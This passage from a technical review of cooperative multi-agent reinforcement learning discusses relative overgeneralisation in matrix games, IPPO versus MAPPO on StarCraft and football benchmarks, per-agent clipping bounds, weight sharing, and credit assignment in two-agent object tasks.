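| Agent 2's average | $-6.3$ | $-7.7$ | 3.7 | |

The best joint action is for both agents to play a, but c has the highest average reward for each of them, so they start with c and get 5. Agent 1 then finds that playing b while its partner plays c gives a reward of 6. Once agent 1 switches to b, agent 2 also does better with b, and they get 7. They stop improving at this point because an agent that tries a alone now brings the team a penalty of 30. Claus and Boutilier observed this path in simulations with Q-learning.

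Learners that see the partner's action after each round and store a value for every joint action did not do much better. Their stored values showed which pair of actions was best, but each learner still chose its own action by its average value, weighted by how often the partner had taken each action.

In the penalty game, the agents earn 10 if both play a or both play c, and 2 if both play b. If one plays a and the other c, they receive a penalty $k$. They earn 0 for any other combination. Against a random partner, a and c each average $(10+k)/3$ and b averages 0.67, so b looks best once $k$ is below $-8$.

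Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues trained IPPO on both games in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). Each episode repeated the game 25 times, and the agents shared a network that took an agent ID as input. In the climbing game, IPPO scored 175, or 7 per round, in all five runs. In the penalty game, it scored the full 250 when the penalty was zero, but 50, or 2 per round, at every penalty from $-25$ to $-100$. MAPPO scored the same because these games have no state for its centralised critic to use.

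The shared network is probably not the cause. Two copies of one policy have $p = q$, and in the lifting game their gradient changes sign at the same threshold. Papoudakis and colleagues also found that the matrix games were the only environments where weight sharing did not improve average returns across nine algorithms.

A mild penalty is much less of an obstacle. With $k = -10$, the expected reward for action $a$ is 10 times the partner's probability of choosing $a$ minus 10 times its probability of choosing $c$, so $a$ can become the better choice if the partner favours it even slightly. In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) ran ordinary Q-learning on this version 10,000 times, and it found a best joint action in all but three runs.

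PPO's clipping does not help with the harsh penalties. An agent may take several batches to stop lifting, but the average gradient still makes lifting less likely. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows analytically that policy gradient methods have the same problem in cooperative games with continuous actions.

### Hunters on a grid

*Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) uses a larger version of the problem, based on the stag hunt from game theory. Eight hunters chase eight prey on a ten-by-ten grid, and each hunter sees the five-by-five patch around it. If two hunters next to the same prey try to catch it in the same step, the team earns 10 and both hunters leave the grid with their prey. The team can therefore make at most four catches, for a maximum return of 40. If a hunter tries alone, the team receives a penalty.

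With a penalty of 2, independent Q-learners had a return of 0. In the lifting game's terms, $c$ is only 0.2 and the threshold is one in seven. But a random partner has to be beside the same prey and choose to catch it at the right moment, and an untrained pair seldom manages both. Once the hunters no longer prefer catching, they rarely see a joint catch that could change their estimate of its value.

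Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran IPPO on this task with the same penalty and found that it also suffers from relative overgeneralisation. They describe IPPO as "in principle prone" to this problem.

*Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) varied the penalty in a similar hunt. With no penalty, fully decentralised policies did about as well as a fully centralised policy. As the penalty rose, the decentralised policies learned more slowly and settled on worse behaviour. A typical symptom, according to the paper, is that all the hunters crowd into a corner.

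Böhmer and colleagues solved their task by learning values for pairs of actions, but their hunters exchange messages to choose an action, so independent learners cannot use this method.

### Waiting at the object

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues saw no sign of the problem in their StarCraft tasks. They suggest that when a task lasts many steps, agents can break a difficult simultaneous choice into a sequence of easier ones. One agent could walk up to a heavy object and wait for the other to arrive.

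Suppose the partner is at the object one ninth of the time, lifts with probability 0.9 when it is there and never lifts otherwise. Overall it lifts one time in ten, as in the earlier example with $c = 2$. An agent that cannot see its partner gets the same gradient of $-1.5$. An agent that can see its partner gets $0.9 \times 5 - 2 = 2.5$ when the partner is in place and $-2$ when it is not. The second agent can therefore learn to lift only when its partner is in place, even though the partner behaves the same way for both agents.

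*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) places the climbing game in a grid world where two firefighters have to coordinate to put out a fire. In a layout where the firefighters could observe each other during the moves that decided the outcome, independent learners mostly converged on the better joint policies.

A fixed order of play has a similar effect. If agent 2 sees agent 1's action in the climbing game before choosing, it can learn to match it. Agent 1's actions a, b and c are then worth 11, 7 and 5, so a is the best choice. *Backpropagation Through Agents* (2024) reports that a PPO method with this kind of ordering reached the optimal policy in the climbing and penalty games, once the network received the earlier actions in a richer encoding. However, those agents get each other's actions as input, while independent agents would have to observe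 them in the environment.

One agent also has to grip the object first. Suppose agent 1 grips it and holds on, and its partner joins with probability 0.1 at each step. The team earns 1 if the partner joins before the time window closes. Otherwise, the object slips and the team loses 2. Staying away earns 0.

| Window (steps) | Chance that the partner joins | Value of gripping | Value if each step of waiting costs 0.05 |
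|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | $-1.70$ | $-1.75$ |
| 5 | 0.41 | $-0.77$ | $-0.98$ |
| 10 | 0.65 | $-0.05$ | $-0.37$ |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

Gripping first gains reward on average only if the partner joins more than two thirds of the time, which requires a window of eleven steps in this example. Bornemann and colleagues used ten-step windows in tests that forced their agents to cooperate. If each step of waiting carries a penalty of 0.1, gripping first loses reward on average even with a twenty-step window.

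The partner's chance of joining can rise during training, though. An agent that sees its partner holding the object can secure a reward of 1 and avoid a loss of 2 by joining, so joining should be fairly easy to learn. As the partner gets better at it, gripping first becomes worthwhile in shorter windows. If the partner can't see the waiting agent, it can join only by accident, so its chance of joining doesn't improve. At a 2 per cent chance per step, gripping for twenty steps has an expected reward of about $-1$.

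The hunters in the grid hunt failed even though they had up to 200 steps and could see their surroundings. This may be because the prey move at random, and a hunter that gets next to one cannot hold it until help arrives.

### Pushing a box without messages

Box pushing is a milder form of the problem, because agents that fail to coordinate waste effort but are not penalized. In Ge and Ji (2024), *Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, fifteen simulated agents push a box past obstacles to a goal. Each agent chooses one of six places to push. A sensor in the box gives every agent the goal's location and shows which of eight directions contain an obstacle or wall. The agents cannot sense each other.

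Early in training, the agents' pushes mostly cancel. Fifteen pushes in random directions typically add up to about $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$ pushes' worth of movement, about a quarter of what they would produce in the same direction. The agents therefore learn little about what a joint push in any direction would do.

Ge and Ji address this by making the agents explore together. Before training, every agent gets the same list of 4,000 probability distributions over the six places. At each step, all of them read the same random number, use it to pick a distribution from the list and draw their pushes from that distribution. In simulated single steps, the share of attempts that moved the box at least a third of the maximum distance rose from 21.5 to 89.9 per cent.

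In training, agents with the shared list found shorter routes to the goal. Their success rate began nearly the same as with random exploration but ended higher. The gain was larger when Ge and Ji cut each agent's pushing strength to a third than when they cut it to half, which leaves agents less dependent on each other.

The agents exchange no messages, but they share a signal. It works like the shared random bit in XOR, except that all agents should respond to it in the same way. Such a signal could also help with lifting. If both agents tried to lift mainly on steps marked by a shared number, each one's partner would often be lifting on those steps too, so the gradient for lifting there would be positive. Ge and Ji did not test this, since their agents are not penalized for pushing alone. Ge and Ji also expect their method to do badly where the box needs small, careful movements.

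### Learners that discount failed attempts

Other remedies need no shared signal. They change how an agent learns from bad results, on the assumption that early failures are often the partner's fault. The ones Wei and Luke compared are all forms of Q-learning.

Distributed Q-learning raises its estimate of an action's value when a result is better than the estimate, and never lowers it. It therefore learns what an action is worth with the best possible partner. Hysteretic Q-learning does lower estimates, but more slowly than it raises them. Lenient learning ignores most bad results at first, then gradually ignores fewer of them.

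In Wei and Luke's version of lenient learning, each action has a temperature $T$, which starts at 50 and falls by half a per cent whenever the agent chooses that action. A result at least as good as the current estimate always counts. A worse one counts with probability

$$1 - e^{-1/(\theta T)},$$

where $\theta$ controls how long the leniency lasts. At the default $\theta = 1$, an agent counts 2 per cent of worse results at first and 63 per cent after about 780 tries. In the lifting game with a partner that lifts one time in ten, the true average value of lifting is $-1.7$. An agent that ignores 98 per cent of the failures would estimate it at roughly 0.5, and so would keep trying.

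Wei and Luke tuned each method for each game and counted how many of 10,000 runs found the best joint action. The random version of the climbing game replaces each payoff with a coin flip between two values that average to the original payoff.

| Method | Climbing game | Climbing game with random payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1,661 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 10,000 | 3,874 |
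| Hysteretic Q-learning | 10,000 | 2,558 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,016 |

Random payoffs mislead an optimistic learner because a lucky result looks like a well-coordinated one. When both agents play b, they receive either 14 or 0, while both playing a gives them 10 or 12. An agent that tracks only its best result therefore chooses b. Lenient learning avoids most of these errors by later returning to ordinary averages, but lucky results mislead it if it switches too late, and it falls back into relative overgeneralisation if it switches too early. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* addresses this by learning a normal range of returns for each kind of behaviour and leaving out the punishing values that come from miscoordination.

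Lenient learning also depends on a suitable partner. When Wei and Luke paired a lenient learner with an ordinary Q-learner in the climbing game, only 27 of 10,000 runs succeeded. With a distributed Q-learner as the partner, 9,933 did. Leniency keeps only one agent trying, and that agent can't lift the object if its partner has stopped. The agents can still train independently, but their designer has to give both an optimistic learning rule.

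*Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems Using Cognitive and Machine Models* (2023) reports that lenient and related deep Q-learning methods, which use neural networks, have solved object transport tasks, but describes their performance with more varied random rewards as unclear. Wei and Luke left policy gradient methods to future work. The closest equivalent to leniency in PPO would be to shrink negative advantages early in training and restore them later.

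## StarCraft battles: learning beside teammates that keep changing

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy units, and all the agents receive the same reward. Teams have between 2 and 27 agents, and researchers usually report the percentage of test battles that a trained team wins.

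Most map names list the units. On 6h_vs_8z, for example, six hydralisks fight eight zealots. Hydralisks shoot from a distance and zealots have to get close, so the hydralisks can win by kiting, which means backing away and firing as the zealots approach. How well kiting works for one unit depends on what its teammates do, and their behaviour changes with every update during training.

### IPPO and MAPPO trade places

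In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trained IPPO with shared weights on 16 maps against the built-in AI at its hardest setting. They compared its median win rates after 10 million steps with the MAPPO results then available. The table shows these figures alongside later ones from Yu and colleagues, who also shared weights but tuned the method more thoroughly.

| Map | Agents | IPPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | IPPO, retuned | MAPPO, retuned |
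|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 6 | 80 | 0 | 98.4 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 60 | 9 | 84.4 | 88.3 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 | – | – | 69.5 | 93.8 |

Giving the critic more information initially seemed to hurt performance. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggested this was because the full state is large and contains details irrelevant to the task. Yu and colleagues found that SMAC's ready-made state description also leaves out details that matter to a particular agent, such as which actions are available to it. Critics did better on difficult maps when they received this description together with the agent's own observation.

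Another problem was that battles continue after a unit dies, so a centralised critic still has to predict the team's reward from the dead agent's perspective. Agents are dead in only about a fifth of the steps, so the critic gets little training on these unusual inputs. Yu and colleagues replaced them with zeros and the agent's ID, which worked much better.

After this tuning, MAPPO was ahead, but only slightly on most maps. The four-point difference on 6h_vs_8z is small compared with the 33-point standard deviation across IPPO's runs. The gap is large only on 27m_vs_30m. Yu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Hanabi, a cooperative card game whose players see every hand except their own. IPPO and MAPPO averaged 24.0 and 23.9 points out of 25 with two players, and 20.8 and 23.0 with five. Centralised critics may therefore help more in larger teams.

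Other implementations rank the two methods differently. With shared weights, Papoudakis and colleagues measured best win rates on 3s5z of 17 per cent for IPPO and 96 per cent for MAPPO, while Yu and colleagues got 96.9 per cent with both. On corridor, IPPO led by 82 per cent to 68 in Papoudakis and colleagues' tests. A gap of a few points between IPPO and MAPPO means little, because even one method's win rate on one map can vary a good deal between studies. MAPPO won 90.6 per cent of battles on MMM2 for Yu and colleagues but 71.7 per cent in *GRASP* (2026).

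### Clipping and moving teammates

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also tested which parts of PPO their results depended on. Their full method clips the policy update and limits how far the critic's predictions can move. With both limits removed, it did badly on all six maps they tried. Clipping the policy was essential, but limiting the critic helped only on some maps, including corridor and MMM2.

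The version without clipping did not catch up when its learning rate was lowered, which suggests that clipping does more than slow learning down. A low learning rate makes every step smaller, but many small steps on the same batch can still change the policy a lot, and clipping discourages this.

Their preferred explanation is non-stationarity, meaning that each agent's teammates change while it learns. Suppose a unit's latest batch shows that retreating works because its teammates fired at the pursuing enemy 80 per cent of the time. If the teammates' next update cuts that to 30 per cent, the unit will have learned to retreat when retreating no longer works. If the update cuts it only to 75 per cent, retreating still works about as well. When every agent clips its updates, teammates change less between batches, so each agent's data stay relevant to how they will act next.

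The ablation can't establish this explanation by itself, because PPO also needed clipping in Schulman and colleagues' robot tasks, where there were no teammates.

In Yu and colleagues' experiments with MAPPO, a clip range of 0.05 slowed learning on several maps but gave consistently high final win rates, while ranges of 0.2 and above often led to worse policies. They recommend staying below 0.2, the usual single-agent value. Tens of passes over each batch are common in single-agent control tasks, but 15 were too many on the MMM2 and corridor maps, where 5 or 10 worked well. Both results fit the idea that agents should not change much between batches. If that idea is right, larger teams should need tighter clipping.

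### A limit for the whole team

The reason is that separately clipped changes multiply, so the team's ratio of new to old probability is

$$\rho_{\text{team}} = \rho_1 \rho_2 \cdots \rho_N.$$

The table shows how far this ratio can move in teams of different sizes. Its last column gives the clip range per agent that would keep the team's ratio at or below 1.2.

| Agents | Team's range when each agent stays within 0.8–1.2 | Clip range per agent for a team maximum of 1.2 |
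|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 to 1.44 | 0.095 |
| 5 | 0.33 to 2.49 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.11 to 6.19 | 0.018 |
| 27 | 0.002 to 137 | 0.007 |

The team reaches these extremes only if all the agents' ratios move in the same direction. A team reward makes this more likely because one good result can raise the estimated advantage of every agent's action at once.

Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, turn this observation into a theorem. They start from a known bound for a single agent. It measures a change of policy by its total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the action probabilities. An agent with two actions that moves from 50–50 to 60–40, for example, has a total variation of 0.1. If $\alpha$ is the largest total variation in any state, the new policy $\tilde\pi$ satisfies

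$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge L(\tilde\pi) - \frac{4\xi\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

Here $L(\tilde\pi)$ is the new policy's return, estimated from the old policy's data, and $\xi$ is the largest absolute advantage. The estimate does not account for the new policy reaching different states, and the last term allows for that error.

A team could use this bound directly by acting as one large agent and clipping $\rho_{\text{team}}$, but each agent would then need the other agents' probabilities during training. IPPO agents clip their own ratios instead, so the single-agent proof no longer applies. That proof assumes that only the agent's own policy changes, but teammates' updates also change the chances of moving from one situation to the next.

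Sun and colleagues split this shift into $N$ parts by imagining that the agents switch to their new policies one at a time. They then bound the parts and add them up. For each agent $k$, the result is

$$J(\tilde\pi_k) - J(\pi_k) \ge \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_k(\tilde\pi_j) - \frac{2N\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

$J(\pi_k)$ is the expected return computed from agent $k$'s local states, and $U_k(\tilde\pi_j)$ is the estimated gain from agent $j$'s policy change. In this bound, $\alpha$ is the sum of all the agents' average total variations, so it tends to grow with the number of agents.

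The last step connects $\alpha$ to clipping. If an agent's ratios stay between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1+\epsilon$, its total variation is at most $\epsilon$. A designer can therefore keep $\alpha$ below a limit $\delta$ by setting each agent's $\epsilon$ to $\delta/N$. With $\delta = 0.2$, that is 0.04 for five agents and 0.02 for ten, close to the values in the last column of the table. These limits can be set before training, so agents with separate networks wouldn't have to exchange any information to follow them.

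The theorem assumes that advantages are bounded, that each agent acts on a local state, and that the local states together make up the full state. SMAC agents have a more limited view, so Sun and colleagues gave theirs recurrent networks to compensate. Estimating the gains also requires data gathered when only some of the agents have switched to their new policies. No practical algorithm can collect this data, so they used ordinary batches instead and accepted some bias.

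With the usual discount factors, the bound only limits how much an update can hurt, although they describe it as a guarantee of monotonic improvement. The $U$ terms are advantages weighted by changes in probability, so their sum is at most $2\xi\alpha$. With five agents and $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is $990\,\xi\alpha$. The bound can be positive only if $\gamma$ is below $1/(N+1)$, which is one sixth for five agents. Smaller steps don't help, because the largest possible gain and the penalty shrink at the same rate. In the single-agent bound, halving a small step roughly halves the predicted gain but cuts the penalty to a quarter, so a small enough step in a good direction is certain to help.

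Clipping also enforces the limit only approximately. On a map with five agents, Sun and colleagues saw ratios above 1.2 with a clip range of 0.1, and up to 1.6 with a range of 0.3. More passes over the same batch pushed the ratios further outside the clip range.

Their experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem. With the clip range fixed at 0.1, the team's total change grew almost in proportion to the number of agents. That setting gave steadily rising returns and the best results on four maps. With ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially on 10m_vs_11m and 27m_vs_30m. For maps with many agents, they prefer ranges such as 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03, but 0.01 was too small for teams of five and eight to make much progress. The best range therefore seems to shrink as the team grows, though less sharply than $\delta/N$. All agents in these experiments shared weights.

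Researchers have not followed this advice closely. *Generalized Per-Agent Advantage Estimation for Multi-Agent Policy Optimization* (2026) lists a single clip range of 0.2 for its PPO runs on SMAX, a newer set of battles modelled on SMAC.

A team that improves with every update may still not reach the best joint policy. In the climbing game, both agents playing b is a stable result that earns a reward of 7, although 11 is available. Small updates can make a team's progress towards such a result smoother without helping the team move on to a better one.

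### What separate networks cost

Yu and colleagues also trained MAPPO with a separate policy and critic for every agent. Fu and colleagues report the same runs alongside results for a shared network that receives no agent ID. The table gives median win rates over six seeds.

| Map | Agents | Shared with agent ID | Shared without ID | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 5 | 100 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
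| 1c3s5z | 9 | 100 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 3 | 100 | 96.7 | 93.8 |
| corridor | 6 | 100 | 92.6 | 82.2 |
| 3s5z | 8 | 96.9 | 95.2 | 80.4 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 10 | 96.9 | 86.5 | 78.4 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 5 | 89.1 | 35.3 | 44.4 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 8 | 84.4 | 42.3 | 37.8 |
| MMM2 | 10 | 90.6 | 92.3 | 13.0 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 88.3 | 79.9 | 11.4 |

Separate networks win almost as often as shared ones on the first three maps but far less often on the last two. The gap seems to depend more on how hard the battle is than on the number of agents. Using separate networks lowers the win rate by less than a point with nine agents on 1c3s5z but halves it with five agents on 5m_vs_6m. These results don't fit well with Fu and colleagues' claim that separate networks do about as well as shared ones with few agents and worse with many.

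These agents still had centralised critics, so they were not fully independent. *FP3O* (2023) comes closer to full independence by training IPPO with full, partial and no weight sharing. On 3s5z, IPPO won 87.5 per cent of battles with full sharing and more than 90 per cent with either partial or no sharing. MAPPO won 93.8 per cent in all three conditions, so the drop in win rate that Yu and colleagues found on this map is not inevitable. But 3s5z isn't one of the maps where Yu and colleagues' separate networks collapsed.

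Google Research Football offers another comparison, in which several agents try to score against scripted opponents. Each player observes the whole state of the game, so a centralised critic has no extra information and MAPPO is the same as IPPO. Separate networks here are independent PPO agents that can see everything and share a reward. Fu and colleagues report these median success rates:

| Scenario | Shared with agent ID | Separate |
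|---|---|---|
| Three against one | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Counterattack, easy | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| Counterattack, hard | 68.2 | 67.8 |
| Corner | 27.3 | 21.6 |
| Pass and shoot | 43.4 | 53.3 |
| Run, pass and shoot | 66.6 | 78.8 |

Separate networks clearly outperform shared ones in three scenarios. However, Yu and colleagues reached 94.9 per cent on pass and shoot and 65.5 per cent on the corner with shared weights, far above both the separate and shared results in Fu and colleagues' table. Their average of 76.8 per cent on run, pass and shoot nearly matches that of the separate networks. The two papers may differ in training details, but the comparison suggests that Fu and colleagues' shared networks could have performed better. The safest conclusion is that separate networks can compete with shared ones in football, where full observation removes one of the main difficulties of independent learning.

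Success rates also don't show what a team has learned. In the three-against-one scenario, agents that chose their actions independently took long shots without passing. Fu and colleagues also trained agents that saw their teammates' current actions before choosing their own, and these passed the ball between all three players before scoring. On 3s_vs_5z, agents that saw their teammates' actions spread out across the map so that each drew off one or two enemies. The independent agents never did this but still won nearly all their battles there, so a high win rate doesn't require close cooperation.

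### Less data, more parameters or similar roles

The simplest explanation for the losses on StarCraft is that each separate network has less to learn from. When ten agents share a network, that network learns from up to ten units' experience in every battle, while a separate network learns from only one unit's. The difference could matter a great deal because Yu and colleagues found that MAPPO ended with poor win rates when its batches were below a critical size. Each separate network's batches may fall below that size even if the team plays the same number of battles.

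Fu and colleagues blame model size instead. Ten separate networks have ten times as many parameters in total, but each is no larger than the shared network and controls only one unit. The extra parameters probably matter because there is less data for each one, so the two explanations are much the same. Giving each separate network ten times as many battles per update would test this directly.

Pooled data are so useful because the agents have similar roles. Two marines both have to learn when to retreat and which enemy to shoot, and what one learns is nearly always right for the other. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), weight sharing was critical for MAPPO on SMAC but gave no benefit in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where each agent moves some of the joints of a simulated robot and data from a hip are less useful for controlling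 an ankle. However, that study used the SMAC maps 3m and 2s3z, and Yu and colleagues won 99.1 per cent of battles on 2s3z with separate networks. The effect of sharing evidently depends on the training set-up as well as the task.

The shared network without an ID helps to separate these explanations. On MMM2 and 6h_vs_8z, it does almost as well as the network with an ID, or slightly better, so the agents there seem to need little beyond pooled experience. On 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, it does about as badly as separate networks. Those teams probably need both pooled experience and a way for agents to behave differently from one another, and only the shared network with an ID provides both.

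On SMAX, Tessera and colleagues compared IPPO and MAPPO with shared recurrent networks against *HyperMARL*, which uses a second network to generate different weights for each agent. With teams of up to 20 agents, *HyperMARL* reached similar final win rates, although some shared networks learned slightly faster on the simpler maps. These results also show that giving agents different weights does no harm in itself, as long as the network that generates the weights learns from every agent's experience. However, the *HyperMARL* agents still shared their recurrent layers, and Tessera and colleagues ran no fully separate networks on SMAX, so the effect of full independence there remains unclear.

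### Updating in turn

Recent work on separate policies has mostly tried to coordinate their updates. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced HAPPO, in which agents update one after another so that each learns about its teammates' new policies instead of their old ones. For example, if agent 1's update doubles the probability of an action it took in some sample, agent 2 then gives that sample's advantage twice the weight.

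HAPPO beat IPPO and MAPPO with shared weights in every Multi-Agent MuJoCo task shown in the paper. HAPPO changes both the weight sharing and the order of updates, so these results don't show how much each change contributed. The paper also suggests that shared policies are enough for SMAC.

The weights in HAPPO are products of ratios, which can become very large in large teams. In *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*, Le and Ta (2026) construct a voting game in which the average weight for the $m$-th agent to update grows at least as fast as $1.5^{m-1}/2$, which is more than 300 for the seventeenth agent. On a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, they measured advantage variances as high as a million. To reduce the variance, they cap the product at 1, so that teammates' changes can reduce a sample's weight but never increase it.

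Le and Ta used separate networks in all their main comparisons, including those on three of SMAC's hardest maps. The capped version of HAPPO did best on two of them. MAPPO did slightly better on 27m_vs_30m, even though that map has the largest team in SMAC, but it fell behind on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the units are of different types. Separate policies can learn some of the hardest battles, but HAPPO agents are not independent learners, because they update in turn, pass on how their action probabilities changed, and share an estimate of the joint advantage.

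Le and Ta prove that their method approaches a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no single agent can improve by changing alone. The remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, so halving it takes about four times as many. The 7-point result in the climbing game is also a Nash equilibrium, so reaching one does not guarantee the best joint policy. Le and Ta say it is still an open question whether trust-region methods can bring independently acting agents to that best policy.

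## Sequential object tasks: training two separate networks together

Bornemann and colleagues gave their two PPO agents a new chain of object tasks in every episode, and the agents had to work out what to do during the episode. On a StarCraft map, by contrast, the battle is the same kind every time, so each network can specialise in it.

### Rooms, objects and task trees

The world is a flat set of rooms with wide doorways between them. Each agent sees only the area around it and can walk, turn and grasp, as in the room with the machine. It can also activate objects. The agents can walk through each other, and neither can take an object that the other is holding. These rules limit how much untrained agents interfere with each other.

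Loose objects come in three shapes and three colours, which makes nine kinds. Their uses change between episodes, so a red circle that is essential in one may be useless in the next. There are also four kinds of large, fixed objects, such as landmarks, which always work in the same way. Five types of subtask use these objects:

| Subtask | What the agents have to do |
|---|---|
| Activate landmarks | Find and activate one landmark, or two within 300 steps of each other |
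| Lemon hunt | Activate loose objects until one turns into a "lemon", then consume it |
| Crafting | Bring together two objects that react, which creates a new object or makes one disappear |
| In-out machine | Carry the right object to a machine that turns it into a different one |
| Drop-off point | Carry the right object to a fixed point, where it disappears |

One agent can complete any of these alone, but two should be faster if they split up.

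Each task tree consists of three subtasks, and the environment builds it backwards. It first picks an end condition, either that a certain object exists or that it no longer exists. It then picks a subtask that achieves this condition, and earlier subtasks that produce the objects needed for later subtasks.

Suppose the end condition is that no green triangle exists. In the last stage, a drop-off point could remove the triangle. In the middle stage, a red circle and a blue square combine to make the triangle. In the first stage, an in-out machine turns a blue circle into the red circle. The episode would start with a blue circle, a blue square, the machine and the drop-off point, and neither agent would have any information about the plan.

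One agent might find the blue circle and carry it to the drop-off point, where nothing happens. It then tries the machine, and at step 200 the circle turns red. The other agent is several rooms away with the blue square and can detect this only from the reward in its next input. At step 450, the agents bring the red circle and the blue square together. At step 800, one of them carries the triangle to the drop-off point.

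### Rewards and memory

The shared reward that the agents receive at every step after completing a stage grows exponentially with the stage. If it were 1 after the first stage, 2 after the second and 4 after the third, the episode above would earn

$$250 \times 1 + 350 \times 2 + 200 \times 4 = 1{,}750.$$

If the agents had used the machine 100 steps earlier and then kept the same pace, they would have spent 100 more steps at the highest rate and earned another 400. The scheme therefore rewards them for getting faster even at stages they almost always complete. Bornemann and colleagues found that it worked significantly better than equal rewards for all stages. The agents also improved smoothly from one stage to the next, without a planned sequence of easier tasks.

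Each agent has its own network, built to the same design. Convolutional layers, which pick out features in an image, process the agent's view. The network combines their output with the agent's last action and last reward, then passes the result to a recurrent layer of 256 units. Two small branches produce the policy and the critic's prediction.

This design is typical of meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to adapt quickly to any task from a given range. *Meta-World+* (2025), a set of benchmark tasks for such agents, lists a recurrent method called RL² as one of the field's two best-known approaches. The agent learns at two speeds, since PPO changes the weights between batches of episodes, while the recurrent layer's activity changes at every step and can hold what the agent has found out so far.

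Because the useful objects differ each time, the weights can store a way of searching for a tree's solution, such as bringing objects together and moving on if nothing happens, but not the solution itself. Four loose objects make six pairs. If only one works, an agent that remembers which pairs failed needs 3.5 attempts on average, while one that picks a random pair each time needs 6.

Training lasted 750,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each. The agents updated their networks after each batch of 480 episodes, for about 1,560 batches in total. The example command on the project's code page, *Code for Emergence of collective open-ended exploration from Decentralized Meta-Reinforcement learning*, sets a batch of 128,000 steps, which is only 128 full-length episodes. This setting is worth checking before repeating the experiment.

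### Pairs that only train together become unequal

When Bornemann and colleagues trained the agents only in joint episodes, the pair usually failed the third stage, mainly by running out of time. Tests with each agent alone showed that one had become much more capable than the other.

In a second version of the training, about half of the episodes were solo, with each agent in a separate world with its own task tree. This made the agents better on their own and reduced the difference between them. They also did much better as a pair, completing most subtasks at all three stages and solving more than 70 per cent of task trees.

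Each agent played the same number of episodes in both versions, so the solo episodes did not give it more experience. But they added variety because each solo episode used two worlds. A batch of 480 episodes contained about 720 worlds instead of 480.

The paper's text doesn't give the number of training runs for either version. This matters because the result concerns how two networks with random starting weights diverge, and how far they diverge could vary a lot between runs.

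### Why a capable partner weakens the signal

Bornemann and colleagues attribute the inequality to credit assignment, since an agent may be wandering elsewhere when its partner earns the shared reward. With the values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used in StarCraft, whatever either agent does ten steps before an unexpected reward still gets about 54 per cent as much credit as what it does when the reward arrives.

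*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes the rewards an agent receives from its partner's success as spurious. These rewards don't consistently favour any behaviour, because an idle agent may be walking left when its partner succeeds in one episode and right in the next. The effects cancel out over many episodes, but they add noise, which is a bigger problem when the agent's own contribution is small.

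Suppose a subtask pays 1 if at least one agent completes it. An agent that makes an effort succeeds 40 per cent of the time, and its partner independently succeeds with probability $b$. The effort raises the team's chance of success by

$$\big[1 - 0.6(1-b)\big] - b = 0.4(1-b).$$

This is 0.32 if the partner succeeds 20 per cent of the time, but only 0.04 if the partner succeeds 90 per cent of the time, because the team would then usually have succeeded anyway.

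The noise also changes, because the variance of the reward is $P(1-P)$ when the team succeeds with probability $P$. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (2018) defines the signal-to-noise ratio of a policy update as the square of its expected size divided by its variance. Averaging over $S$ episodes multiplies this ratio by $S$, so the number of attempts an agent needs is proportional to the variance divided by the square of the effect. The last column of the table shows how many attempts make the effect twice as large as its standard error.

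| Partner's success rate | Team's success rate with effort | Gain from effort | Variance | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (solo) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.250 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.056 | 141 |

With the better partner, the reward is less noisy, but the gain from effort is only an eighth as large, so the agent needs about 14 times as many attempts to learn that its effort helps. This assumes the critic's estimate of the success rate without effort is already correct. If the agent also has to estimate that rate from an equal number of episodes without effort, it needs about 23 times as many attempts.

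*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017) finds a similar pattern in a simple cooperative task. With each added agent, the gradient's variance falls, but its expected size falls faster, so a step in the right direction becomes less likely.

A small difference in skill can also grow. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two agents' chances of completing the subtask. The team's success rate is

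$$J = 1 - (1-x)(1-y),$$

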